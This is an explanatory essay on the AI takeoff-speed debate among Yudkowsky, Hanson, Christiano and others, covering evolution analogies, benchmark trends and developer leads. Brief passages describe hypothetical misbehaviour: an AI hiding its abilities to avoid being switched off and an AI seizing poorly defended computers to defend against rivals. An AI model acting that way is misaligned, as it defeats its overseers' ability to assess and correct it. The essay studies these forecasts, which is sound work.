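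The way people build modern AI makes such oversights more likely. Programmers choose a general design, and an automatic training process then sets billions of numbers that the programmers can't easily interpret. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow. If general intelligence arrives as a by-product like this, the developers are in much the same position as natural selection, and Christiano's exception for features nobody is trying to improve would apply.

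This is Ngo's best objection, but it doesn't fully remove the difference between engineers and evolution. Developers test a finished model on many tasks, compare it with competing models and keep the methods that worked. Christiano had conceded that abrupt shifts in what is being optimised often happen within a single training run, but said they don't happen across the whole field of AI research.

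Ngo also gave a reason to expect AI's usefulness to rise smoothly. People can fill the gaps in a system's abilities, so a program that drafts contracts but can't check them is still worth paying for. A wild animal gets no such help and needs a full set of abilities to survive. Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and said he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

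### Yudkowsky's answer

In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied section by section to "Takeoff speeds", and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the reply and the chat.

Christiano had said that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution didn't optimise them to be useful. Yudkowsky said it was because they aren't *general*. To build the first nuclear power station, people had to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that none of their ancestors had needed. Natural selection couldn't have prepared a brain for each of these separately, but brains it had selected for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans could learn them all.

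Natural selection produced human intelligence by adding fairly few genes to an animal like a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky concluded that in some designs for minds, a small addition produces ability in many new fields at once. He thought this was a fact about minds, so it would hold whatever evolution had been selecting for.

He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for generality. GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero already covered more subjects than an animal at a similar stage would, though he thought their abilities were shallower. But progress could look different without being smooth. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, found reasons to set aside each exception, and then returned to the default without explaining why AI would follow it.

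That criticism is partly fair. The difference between evolution and engineering weakens the evidence for a jump, but it isn't evidence against one. Christiano does have a separate reason to expect smooth progress. He argues that many competing developers will already have taken the easy gains, though this requires them to be working on the approaches that offer those gains.

Yudkowsky doubted that the path to powerful AI would lie where everyone was already investing, though he accepted that it might. He said the Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear pile were working away from where most of the money in transport or weapons was going. He also noted that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. These examples show that a nearly complete design can have almost no effect. But he picked them because they were sudden,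 so they don't show how often this happens.

The two men came closest to agreeing on when generality would appear. Christiano argued that if generality is extremely helpful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general AIs will be weaker than people. Yudkowsky called this very plausible. This matters because the step that separates humans from chimpanzees would then happen while AI was still weak. But he replied that a developer might give such a system a hundred times more computing power, and nothing guaranteed that it would then take five years to become dangerous.

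Christiano answered that progress would speed up noticeably, but not jump, around the time AI came to contribute as much to AI research as people do. Suppose people add one unit of progress a year, while AI adds an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its contribution every year. Total progress is then about 1.1 units in the first year, 1.5 in the third, 2 in the fourth, when AI matches people, and 5 in the sixth. Christiano thought culture had overtaken genetic evolution in the same way, when it became equally fast.

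His scenario still ends very quickly. He suggested that once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. Ngo thought both men's predictions were so much faster than mainstream views that comparing them with each other mattered less than comparing them with Hanson's.

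Yudkowsky thought the last stage would be faster still. People took about 10,000 years, an instant in evolutionary time, to go from being mediocre at improving their ways of thinking to building AI. He suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a month. The proportion is about right, since 10,000 years is 0.14% of the seven million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees', and 0.14% of AI's seventy-year history is about five weeks.

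But there's no good reason to scale the times like this. Culture was quick compared with genetic evolution because people learn much faster than genes change. AI research already moves at the speed of people, so AI would have to outpace its researchers by a similar factor to produce the same contrast. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI would be relative to people, and we can't learn that from the history of hominins.

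Christiano thought a hard takeoff would be more likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then suddenly started, or if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. In either case, a large improvement that would normally be spread over years could arrive all at once.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares revived the threshold argument in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that an AI would at some point start to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and called this the "sharp left turn". He thought the AI might not need any training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers.

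Soares also predicted that the AI's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, would not carry over to the new fields. He compared this to natural selection, which favoured people who had more descendants, though people went on to invent condoms. An AI could make the leap in ability without losing its alignment, so the two claims are separate, and only the one about ability concerns the speed of takeoff.

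Like the threshold in "Hard Takeoff", the leap wouldn't require self-improvement. But Soares gave a reason to expect generality that the 2008 post lacked. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so an AI that learns enough different tasks should tend to develop skills that work everywhere. This is a sensible account of why AI might become general, but it doesn't imply that the change would be sudden, since a system could learn these shared lessons a few at a time.

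Soares cited airspeed, altitude and the weight an animal can carry as evidence of a sudden change. Using machines, humans have far exceeded every other species on all three. But people first flew in balloons in 1783, roughly 300,000 years after our species appeared. Like human population, these measures rose sharply as technology advanced.

He knew people would answer that natural selection was an unintelligent designer, that humans weren't far above the trend, or that culture was the cause. He chose not to argue these points further in that essay.

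### Was it only a bottleneck?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope made the most detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argued that humans advanced so quickly because they got past a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and only small changes to the species' genes carry over. Humans became able to pass on some of what they had learned, so later generations could build on knowledge that would otherwise have been lost.

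Pope made a rough estimate of this resource. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, that is still equivalent to about 120,000 adjustments, so culture would move roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The estimate assumes that one adjustment to a brain achieves as much as one generation of natural selection. Nobody knows whether this is right, although Pope thought the brain's adjustments were probably better. His conclusion that culture is much faster would hold even if a generation of selection achieved as much as a thousand adjustments, because culture would still be about 120 times as fast.

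On this account, individual brains could have improved smoothly throughout. AI developers already save what their systems learn. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of splitting it among millions of small models that they delete afterwards. Some researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process designs an inner process that does the learning. In one such method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later researchers got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner process.

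Developers usually train each major new model from scratch, which wastes some earlier work, but reusing that work wouldn't save them much. If each model takes ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope argued that once we know why humans took off, and know that the reason doesn't apply to AI, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI at all. He compared evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because its owners fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can't learn anything about their own fuel tanks from those explosions.

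He did think AI could take off quickly by other routes. It could contribute to AI research or gather its own training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than people can. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release such a large unused resource. He also expected the gains to be narrower, since an AI that collects biological data gets better mainly at biology.

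### Replies to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Pope's last step was much too strong, because explaining one development in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant. If we rejected every comparison whose mechanism differed from AI's, we would have hardly any left. Pope's conclusion also requires his explanation to be complete. Someone who is 80% sure that it is should still give the human case about a fifth of the weight it would otherwise have.

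The AI researcher Jan Kulveit questioned the explanation itself in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. He argued that we can't assume a trait that makes humans unusual today is what first set them apart. Human children absorb far more knowledge from others than young chimpanzees do, but this ability might have developed after the change began. He gave the example of chihuahuas, which differ from wolves in many ways, though nobody thinks their ancestors became chihuahuas because they had a hidden surplus of loyalty and harmlessness. He thought this partly invalidated Pope's conclusions about AI.

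Pope also described the bottleneck as more complete than it was. Chimpanzees have local traditions, and even bumblebees can learn from others what they can't work out alone. So our ancestors already passed on some of what they learned, and they probably became good enough at it for improvements to build up faster than the group lost them.

This weaker version of Pope's explanation is more plausible, but it no longer rules out a change in the brain. If a slightly better memory or a new ability to teach took our ancestors past that point, then a small change in individuals did have an enormous effect. Pope could still say that the effect was so large because of the wasted learning, and that AI developers waste much less.

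AI does have something like the old bottleneck in one respect. When a copy of a model works out how to do a difficult job, the solution is usually lost at the end of the session unless someone saves it. Half a million copies could each make the same discovery and lose it. A method that let a model permanently keep what its copies learn could therefore bring a large gain.

The gain from pooling what copies of a model learn would probably be much smaller than the gain humans got from culture. The hardware that trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days could produce roughly 43 trillion words in the next 100 days by running copies of it. That is about three times the number of words the model learned from, whereas Pope's estimate for the brain involved a factor of a billion. Developers also already recover some of what copies learn by saving the copies' notes and training new models on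 their work.

### Can AI judge its own ideas?

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) argues that progress requires people to pass on knowledge, select good ideas from bad ones, and build on the good ones without any fixed limit. Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, thought Pope had explained only the first of these.

He gave the example of a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. They can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice.

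Computers can improve by themselves in a similar way if they have a reliable way to check whether they are right. The game-playing program AlphaZero had the rules of chess, and AI that writes formal proofs can use software that checks every step. No such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business. Byrnes argued that an AI able to make its own judgements in these fields and keep building on them could go far beyond what people know.

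This is also a reply to Pope's claim that AI would need new data to become good at a new subject. Byrnes agreed that experiments matter, but argued that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. Many useful results may still be found in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

In early 2025 he thought publicly available AI models couldn't do all of this to any significant degree, because what they worked out in a session didn't change their permanent knowledge. That may no longer be true, and he added at the time that unreleased models might already be starting to do it.

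If Byrnes is right, AI could still reach a threshold that has little to do with copying human culture. But the underlying ability could improve gradually. As with the 18-step stone tools, a small gain in accuracy at each step could make long arguments much more reliable. Developers who had measured the AI's judgement one step at a time would have expected this.

In another essay from 2025, Byrnes predicted that a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain would eventually overtake language models. He expected it to need much less computing power and to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little further research. The human case would be more relevant to such an AI because its design would be closer to ours, and the gradual progress of language models would be less reassuring. However, such a design would have to exist and stay undiscovered while many people were looking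 for better ones.

### What each cause would mean for AI

Unlike early humans, language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and developers can copy them with all their learning intact. What these differences imply depends on what caused the human jump.

| Possible cause of the human jump | Does AI already have it? | What to expect if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons in much the same design | Developers keep making models larger | Gradual gains, unless one modest increase in size has an unusually large effect |
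| A new ability to relate ideas | Researchers disagree about how well models reason | A possible jump, if models still lack it |
| More accurate copying of knowledge | Yes; copies of a model are exact | No further jump from better copying |
| Judging new ideas and building on them | Partly, and more easily where software can check the answer | A possible jump when models can keep what they discover in any subject |
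| A change in motivation | Developers can set a model to work on any subject | Little reason to expect a similar jump |
| A long cascade of small changes | AI progress already has many steps | Fast progress if the steps come quickly, but no single large jump |

An AI that learns from text can take in thousands of years of human discoveries within months, so it might approach human level in many subjects much faster than hominins did. But this source of progress weakens as the AI catches up with what people have written, and after that it has to make its own discoveries, as people do. So if culture was the main cause of the jump in human ability, the human case suggests a rapid rise towards human knowledge more than a leap far beyond it.

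Copying whole skills from one AI to another, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2013, could still take AI further than culture took humans. But people have never been able to do this, so the human case can't show how much difference it would make.

### A model three times larger

Tom Davidson, who has studied how fast AI might take off, used brain size to turn the comparison with chimpanzees into an amount of computing power. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. The computing power needed to train a language model is approximately proportional to

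N × D

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the amount of training data. If both are three times as large, training takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, or about 10 times.

At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, developers would need 17 months to increase training computing power tenfold. If better algorithms also tripled the effectiveness of that computing power every year, they would need only about 10 months. So an AI as far below us as a chimpanzee might reach human level in about a year. A company with enough spare chips could do it sooner by starting the larger training run immediately.

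The calculation's most important assumption is that brain size accounts for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If much of the gap came from different wiring, a larger model of the same design wouldn't cross it. If much of it came from culture, a tenfold increase might have less effect on a model that has already learned from human writing.

It also assumes that a larger brain learns from proportionately more data, as a larger language model does under the balance developers adopted in 2022. But humans take only about one and a half times as long as chimpanzees to grow up. If we measure experience in years of childhood, the factor is 3 × 1.5, or 4.5, instead of 9. (A human child's experience is richer, since it includes conversation and teaching, and it's hard to say how much this should count.)

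Finally, the analogy requires an AI that resembles a chimpanzee in the relevant way. Language models could write essays long before anyone could build a robot that climbed trees like a chimpanzee, so no stage in their development matches a chimpanzee's overall ability.

Developers have increased the computing power used for training about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade, which is seven tenfold steps. If each step were like the one from a chimpanzee to a human, AI would already have made that leap seven times, which it hasn't. So not every tenfold increase can produce such a leap. One of them might, but we can't tell which from brain size.

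### How much can one case tell us?

We know of only one species that developed science and technology. If we have no idea how often a new kind of mind produces a jump, and treat every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, our estimate for the next case is 50%. After we see one jump, it rises to about 67%. One example can't raise the estimate further under this rule, because the rule assumes that we have no other relevant evidence.

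The history of technology might provide relevant cases. AI Impacts has surveyed how often progress in other technologies jumped, and Ngo expected Christiano to cite its evidence that such jumps are rare. If a survey found 2 jumps in 40 technologies, for example, Laplace's rule of succession would give about a 7% chance of a jump in the next one. Adding the human case as a forty-first example would raise this only to about 9%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI is grouped with human intelligence or with technologies such as ships, telescopes and aeroplanes.

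Ngo thought the comparison with other technologies was somewhat misleading because the computing power available for AI grows exponentially, which might make a new idea more valuable. He suggested comparing AI instead with fields that depend directly on something else that is rapidly getting cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

He seems to have been right about computing power, since the transformer's estimated advantage grew from 77-fold at 2017 scale to 352-fold at 2023 scale. If nobody had found it until 2023, its arrival would have been worth about four years of growth in computing power instead of three. So an important idea that goes unnoticed for longer can cause a bigger jump. But more researchers are looking for such ideas now, which makes a long delay less likely.

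Ngo also thought the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared over 500 million years ago, were plausible further examples from evolution. But both involved bodies and took a very long time, so they add little to what we know about minds.

Even the one case we have is a biased sample. In 2012 Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the argument that AI should be achievable because evolution produced intelligence. They pointed out that anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, so we would see one success whether such successes are common or extremely rare.

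Imagine a thousand planets with animals like chimpanzees. If the next step is easy, 900 of them produce a species that does science. If it's hard, only one does. In both cases, the scientists find that their ancestors took the step. Some philosophers conclude that this observation can't help them decide whether the step is easy or hard. Others think that we should favour an easy step by 900 to 1, because it would produce 900 times as many civilisations in which we might have found ourselves. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the strength of the objection depends on how philosophers settle this dispute, and on other evidence.

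Crows and octopuses can solve difficult problems, although our last common ancestors with them were very simple animals. This suggests that evolution can produce some kinds of intelligence fairly easily, and our own existence doesn't bias this evidence the way it biases evidence from our ancestors. No comparable example exists for the last step, from an animal as clever as an ape to one that does science.

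Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem by arguing that a small change in a brain's design *can* make an enormous difference. One case is enough to show that, however lucky it was. But engineers would have to find such a change before it could produce a jump in AI, and how quickly one evolved in our ancestors may tell us very little about how hard that search would be.

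## Has AI progress since 2008 been sudden, and has any developer pulled away?

Hanson objected to the hard takeoff argument, but in 2008 he thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few weeks. He doubted that a single AI or project would end up with most of the gains. AI progress since then could therefore have been very sudden without proving him wrong, as long as no developer left the others far behind.

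### Hanson's growth modes

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at roughly regular intervals. For hunters and gatherers, he uses population instead of economic output.

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
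| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | The last few centuries | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |
| The next mode | Perhaps this century | A week to a month | 60 to 250 times | – |

The last row doesn't quite follow from the others. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing by 60 gives three months. A doubling time of one week would need a speed-up of nearly 800 times. But even an economy that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold in a year, so the forecast is about as strange either way.

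Hanson also suggests, much more tentatively, that the arrival of humans was an earlier change in growth mode. For the period before humans, he measures growth by the size of animal brains, which he thinks doubled 16 times. If those doublings happened between 600 million and 2 million years ago, brain size doubled about every 37 million years. The hunters' population then doubled about 150 times as fast, which fits the later pattern well.

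However, this compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. A rabbit population can double within a year while rabbits' brains hardly change, so switching from brain growth to population growth produces a large jump by itself. Hanson's figure for hunters is also weak, because he gets it by assuming steady growth from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* who had modelled the long-run data thought it was so bad that sophisticated mathematics might be no more useful than verbal argument.

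Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already found that a sum of exponential curves fits two million years of estimated output well. In such a sum, a new mode of growth can take people by surprise. Suppose a new kind of business makes up a millionth of the world economy and doubles every month. After 10 months it's still only a thousandth of the economy, and most people haven't noticed it. After 20 months it's as large as everything else combined. Its growth rate never changed, so anyone who had tracked it separately could have predicted this.

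Hanson thinks the next growth mode could come from machines that do most mental work as well as people, even if they don't redesign themselves. Factories could make these machines much faster than families can raise new workers, each machine would cost less as computers got cheaper, and wider use of computers would lead to more innovations in computing.

Hanson compares improving machines to a rising sea. Tasks that people do better are land, and tasks that machines do better are under water. If much of the land is a flat plateau just above sea level, a small further rise floods nearly all of it, so steady improvement in machines could change the economy very abruptly. In Hanson's version, the plateau exists because the first machines to reach it are copies of human brains, which are about as good as people at almost everything. Language models' abilities are much more uneven, so they should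 overtake people at different tasks at different times.

### Can a winner keep its secrets?

Hanson argued that each new growth mode had favoured its pioneers less than the last, and gave three possible reasons in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post.

Information leaks more easily than it used to. Chimpanzees had no way to copy our ancestors' better brains. Farmers displaced many hunters, but hunters could take up farming, and factory owners could later copy a steam engine.

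Economies have also become more dependent on one another. Britain began the industrial revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, which traded with it and soon had factories too. Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to the rest of the world.

The last concerns how many generations fit into a lead. If pioneers stay ahead for a tenth of a doubling time, and a generation lasts 25 years, the first humans would have had a lead of 1,000 generations, the first farmers fewer than four generations, and the first industrialists only 18 months. A lineage that reproduces a little faster than its rivals can displace them in 1,000 generations but not in 18 months.

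Hanson acknowledged that this last reason depends on the length of a generation. If an economy of AIs doubled every month, a tenth of a doubling time would be three days, which is long enough for 72 generations of an AI that can copy itself in an hour. He considered the other two reasons more robust, and concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality.

Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't install an AI's improvements in their own brains, but other AIs could copy those improvements quite easily if they ran on similar software. One AI could leave the others behind only if something else kept its improvements from spreading to them.

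He suggested several possibilities in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. If competing AIs have very different designs, an improvement to one may not work in another. A project that expects to win everything has much less reason to share than a scientist who wants recognition. He thought the desire for recognition was one reason Engelbart had shared the mouse. And an AI that takes over the Internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against its rivals.

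A reader of Hanson's post made the simpler objection that AI companies can hide their methods more easily than farmers and manufacturers can. Anyone can look at a field or take a machine apart, but an AI company can keep its program on its own servers and sell only the answers.

### What did they actually predict?

Many people now say events have proved one side right, so it helps to separate what the two men predicted from what others have since inferred.

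Yudkowsky gave more than one timescale for a fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that "fast" meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. But on 11 December 2008 he wrote, without giving his reasons, that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had often been done.

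He also expected a period of ordinary progress first. He told Hanson it would take "some number of years" to push an AI up to the critical point, after which it could improve itself strongly without help.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will people build advanced AI? | By writing it, with the help of deep insights | More likely by copying human brains | Developers train large networks, which is neither |
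| How much will it have to learn from? | Little at first; a small group of teachers would be enough | A vast stock of knowledge | Trillions of words |
| How fast will the main change be? | Hours to two years, after a critical point | The economy will double in weeks | Neither has happened |
| Will one project dominate? | Yes, after the critical point | No, inequality will be moderate | No project dominates, but nobody has clearly reached the critical point |

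Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky does well on the first question, and Hanson does better on the second. The last two questions were the real subject of the debate, and we can't yet tell from the record who is right about them.

For the live debate in 2011, they agreed on a motion that would be easier to check. According to *Debating Yudkowsky*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. But this too can be tested only after an intelligence explosion.

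*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore scores their incidental predictions about matters that should become clear before superintelligence arrives. Even these are hard to judge. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AIs would pass knowledge to one another, and one commenter gave Yudkowsky this point because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. The same commenter would have given Hanson the point on human knowledge, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating experts, but thought it would be reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions.

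The expectation that AI would improve smoothly comes mostly from Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year, and over eight years before it first doubled in two. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

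Yudkowsky had several reasons to think economic output would give little warning. Governments might take years to allow self-driving cars after the cars worked, so an important ability might hardly appear in the statistics. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off. And progress that looks smooth to historians might not have looked smooth at the time.

The essay illustrates that last point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI improves at the same rate in both years, but only people already measuring the right thing would know it.

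### Steady on average, abrupt on single tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to a general measure of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In a later update, with data to September 2026, the rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend.

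By this measure, the main change of pace since GPT-4 came out in 2023 less than doubled the rate of progress. That is far smaller than Hanson's changes of mode, which made economic growth 60 to 250 times as fast, although points on the index and percentages of economic output measure different things.

Steady progress can also be fast. If each point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a 15-point gain takes about eight times as much. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in what developers put in.

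Progress on a single test can look sudden. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when it released the puzzles in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models fairly. A harness is the software that connects a model to a puzzle and manages its notes. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with another harness that used features designed by OpenAI. So changing the harness can add more than 37 percentage points without changing the model.

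Whether even the rise to 62.7% was a discontinuity depends on the scale. Percentages are squeezed at both ends, so statisticians often convert them to odds. A score of 0.5% is odds of about 1 to 199, a score of 30.2% is about 0.43 to 1, and 62.7% is about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month from March to July, and they did so again from July to September. That's astonishingly fast, but on this scale there's no sign of a sudden break. (With only three scores, from models by two companies, there's also not much chance of seeing one.)

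Hanson gave a reason in 2008 to expect steady averages. A large system has many parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one does little for the whole. He noted that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology had much effect on the figures.

The same reasoning makes a smooth index weak evidence that abilities grow smoothly. If AI went from 0% to 100% on each of 50 tests within a month, and those jumps were spread evenly over five years, the average score would rise steadily, by about 1.7 points a month. The index isn't a simple average, but it also combines many tests. It would show a general threshold, where ability jumped in many subjects at once, and it hasn't shown one. But it could easily miss a jump in one ability, even if that ability were AI research.

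### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this argument about language models a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but small models don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of their dozens of examples, models could hardly do simple arithmetic until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

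Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets most of the digits right still scores zero. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

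The same effect could make 18-step stone tools appear suddenly. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that the underlying skill often improves predictably, but they didn't show that its usefulness does. The jump can still matter, because a bank has no use for software that gets only most of the digits right.

Their explanation also doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then began to improve. The threshold remained even with scores that give partial credit.

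None of this work measures how long abilities take to develop, though. The two largest models in the original GPT-3 family differed 13-fold in size, and their developers trained them on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 13 times as much computing power to train. Training computing power has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 13-fold increase takes 19 months. An ability that seems to appear suddenly between two models on a chart could therefore have taken a year and a half to develop.

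### Has any developer pulled away?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led its rivals for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Leads since then have usually been shorter. For example, the lead on ARC-AGI-3 changed twice in about six months. A Google model led with 0.37% in ARC Prize's first report in March 2026, a revision in April put Anthropic first, and OpenAI led by September.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a broader index. On 7 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on it at 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

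Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test of how quickly abilities spread beyond the leading developers. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The gap was still moderate in September 2026, when the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, about 12 points behind the leader.

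Secrecy hasn't worked very well so far. When OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, it hid most of the model's working from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with similar abilities and published its training method. Competitors can learn a lot from knowing that something is possible, and they can hire one another's researchers.

This supports Hanson's view on leaks, but public tests cover only models that companies have made available, so they can't show how far ahead a company may be in private. A lead of a few months might also matter much more if progress sped up.

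Suppose a rival is always three months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only 19% more able. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as able, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as able. The gap grows only because the leader improves more in the same three months, not because it gets better at keeping secrets.

Hanson's argument avoids this problem if rivals also copy faster, so that the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. That seems plausible when copying means running another company's published program, but less plausible when it means building a chip factory or persuading an engineer to move. A reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* worried that, even without any large insights, the first AI to outperform the best human researchers might have ten or a hundred times as many ideas a week as they do. How much this would help its owner depends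 on how long rivals go without a comparable AI.

There is good evidence that no developer has pulled away so far, but it comes from a period in which people still do much of the research, at roughly human speed.

### How much research does AI now do?

A change from human to machine researchers should appear first inside the AI laboratories, but nearly all the figures come from the companies that run them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

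The same company didn't find that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. On this simple model, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace.

The model could be too pessimistic, because AI can also speed up work that people lead, or try experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be too optimistic, because AI may have taken over the easier work first, and checking its results takes people's time.

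It's hard to say how long such a trend could continue. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. AI's share of the work can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing 26-fold every six months. The speed of research has no such limit, and it could rise most steeply as the last tasks that need people disappear. On the same simple model, raising AI's share from 26% to 52% increases the speed from 1.35 times to 2.1 times, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases the speed from 10 times to 20 times.

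In this way, steady automation can produce a sudden acceleration without any new insight. It's also worth looking at what AI can't yet do, because that determines how fast research goes once everything else takes almost no time.

### What the debaters think now

Both men have said that the evidence since 2008 supports them, or at least doesn't count against them. The first big test was Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, years before most experts had expected it. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it was better than the version that had won.

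Yudkowsky had failed to predict AlphaGo's fast gains and had lost money betting against them. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he wrote that he was wrong because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He had thought that such fast gains would need self-improvement or human-like generality, but AlphaGo needed neither. He therefore took his own mistake as evidence against Hanson, who had expected progress to need many small insights and a great deal of knowledge.

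This is partly fair. AlphaGo Zero used one fairly simple method and no human knowledge of how to play well, which makes it very different from Cyc. Hanson replied that one capable system with one simple tool is little evidence. He wanted to know how complicated the strongest *broad* systems are, and Go is a very narrow subject.

Arimaa, another board game, gives a different impression, because its winning program improved through many separate changes. Arimaa's inventor designed it to be hard for computers, and the program beat the best human players at about the same time. It had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many small ones added the rest. Hanson expected roughly this distribution, with a few larger improvements and many minor ones.

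AlphaGo was also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about local takeoff than for his claim about speed. DeepMind published its method, and within a year or so volunteers and other companies had built strong programs of the same kind.

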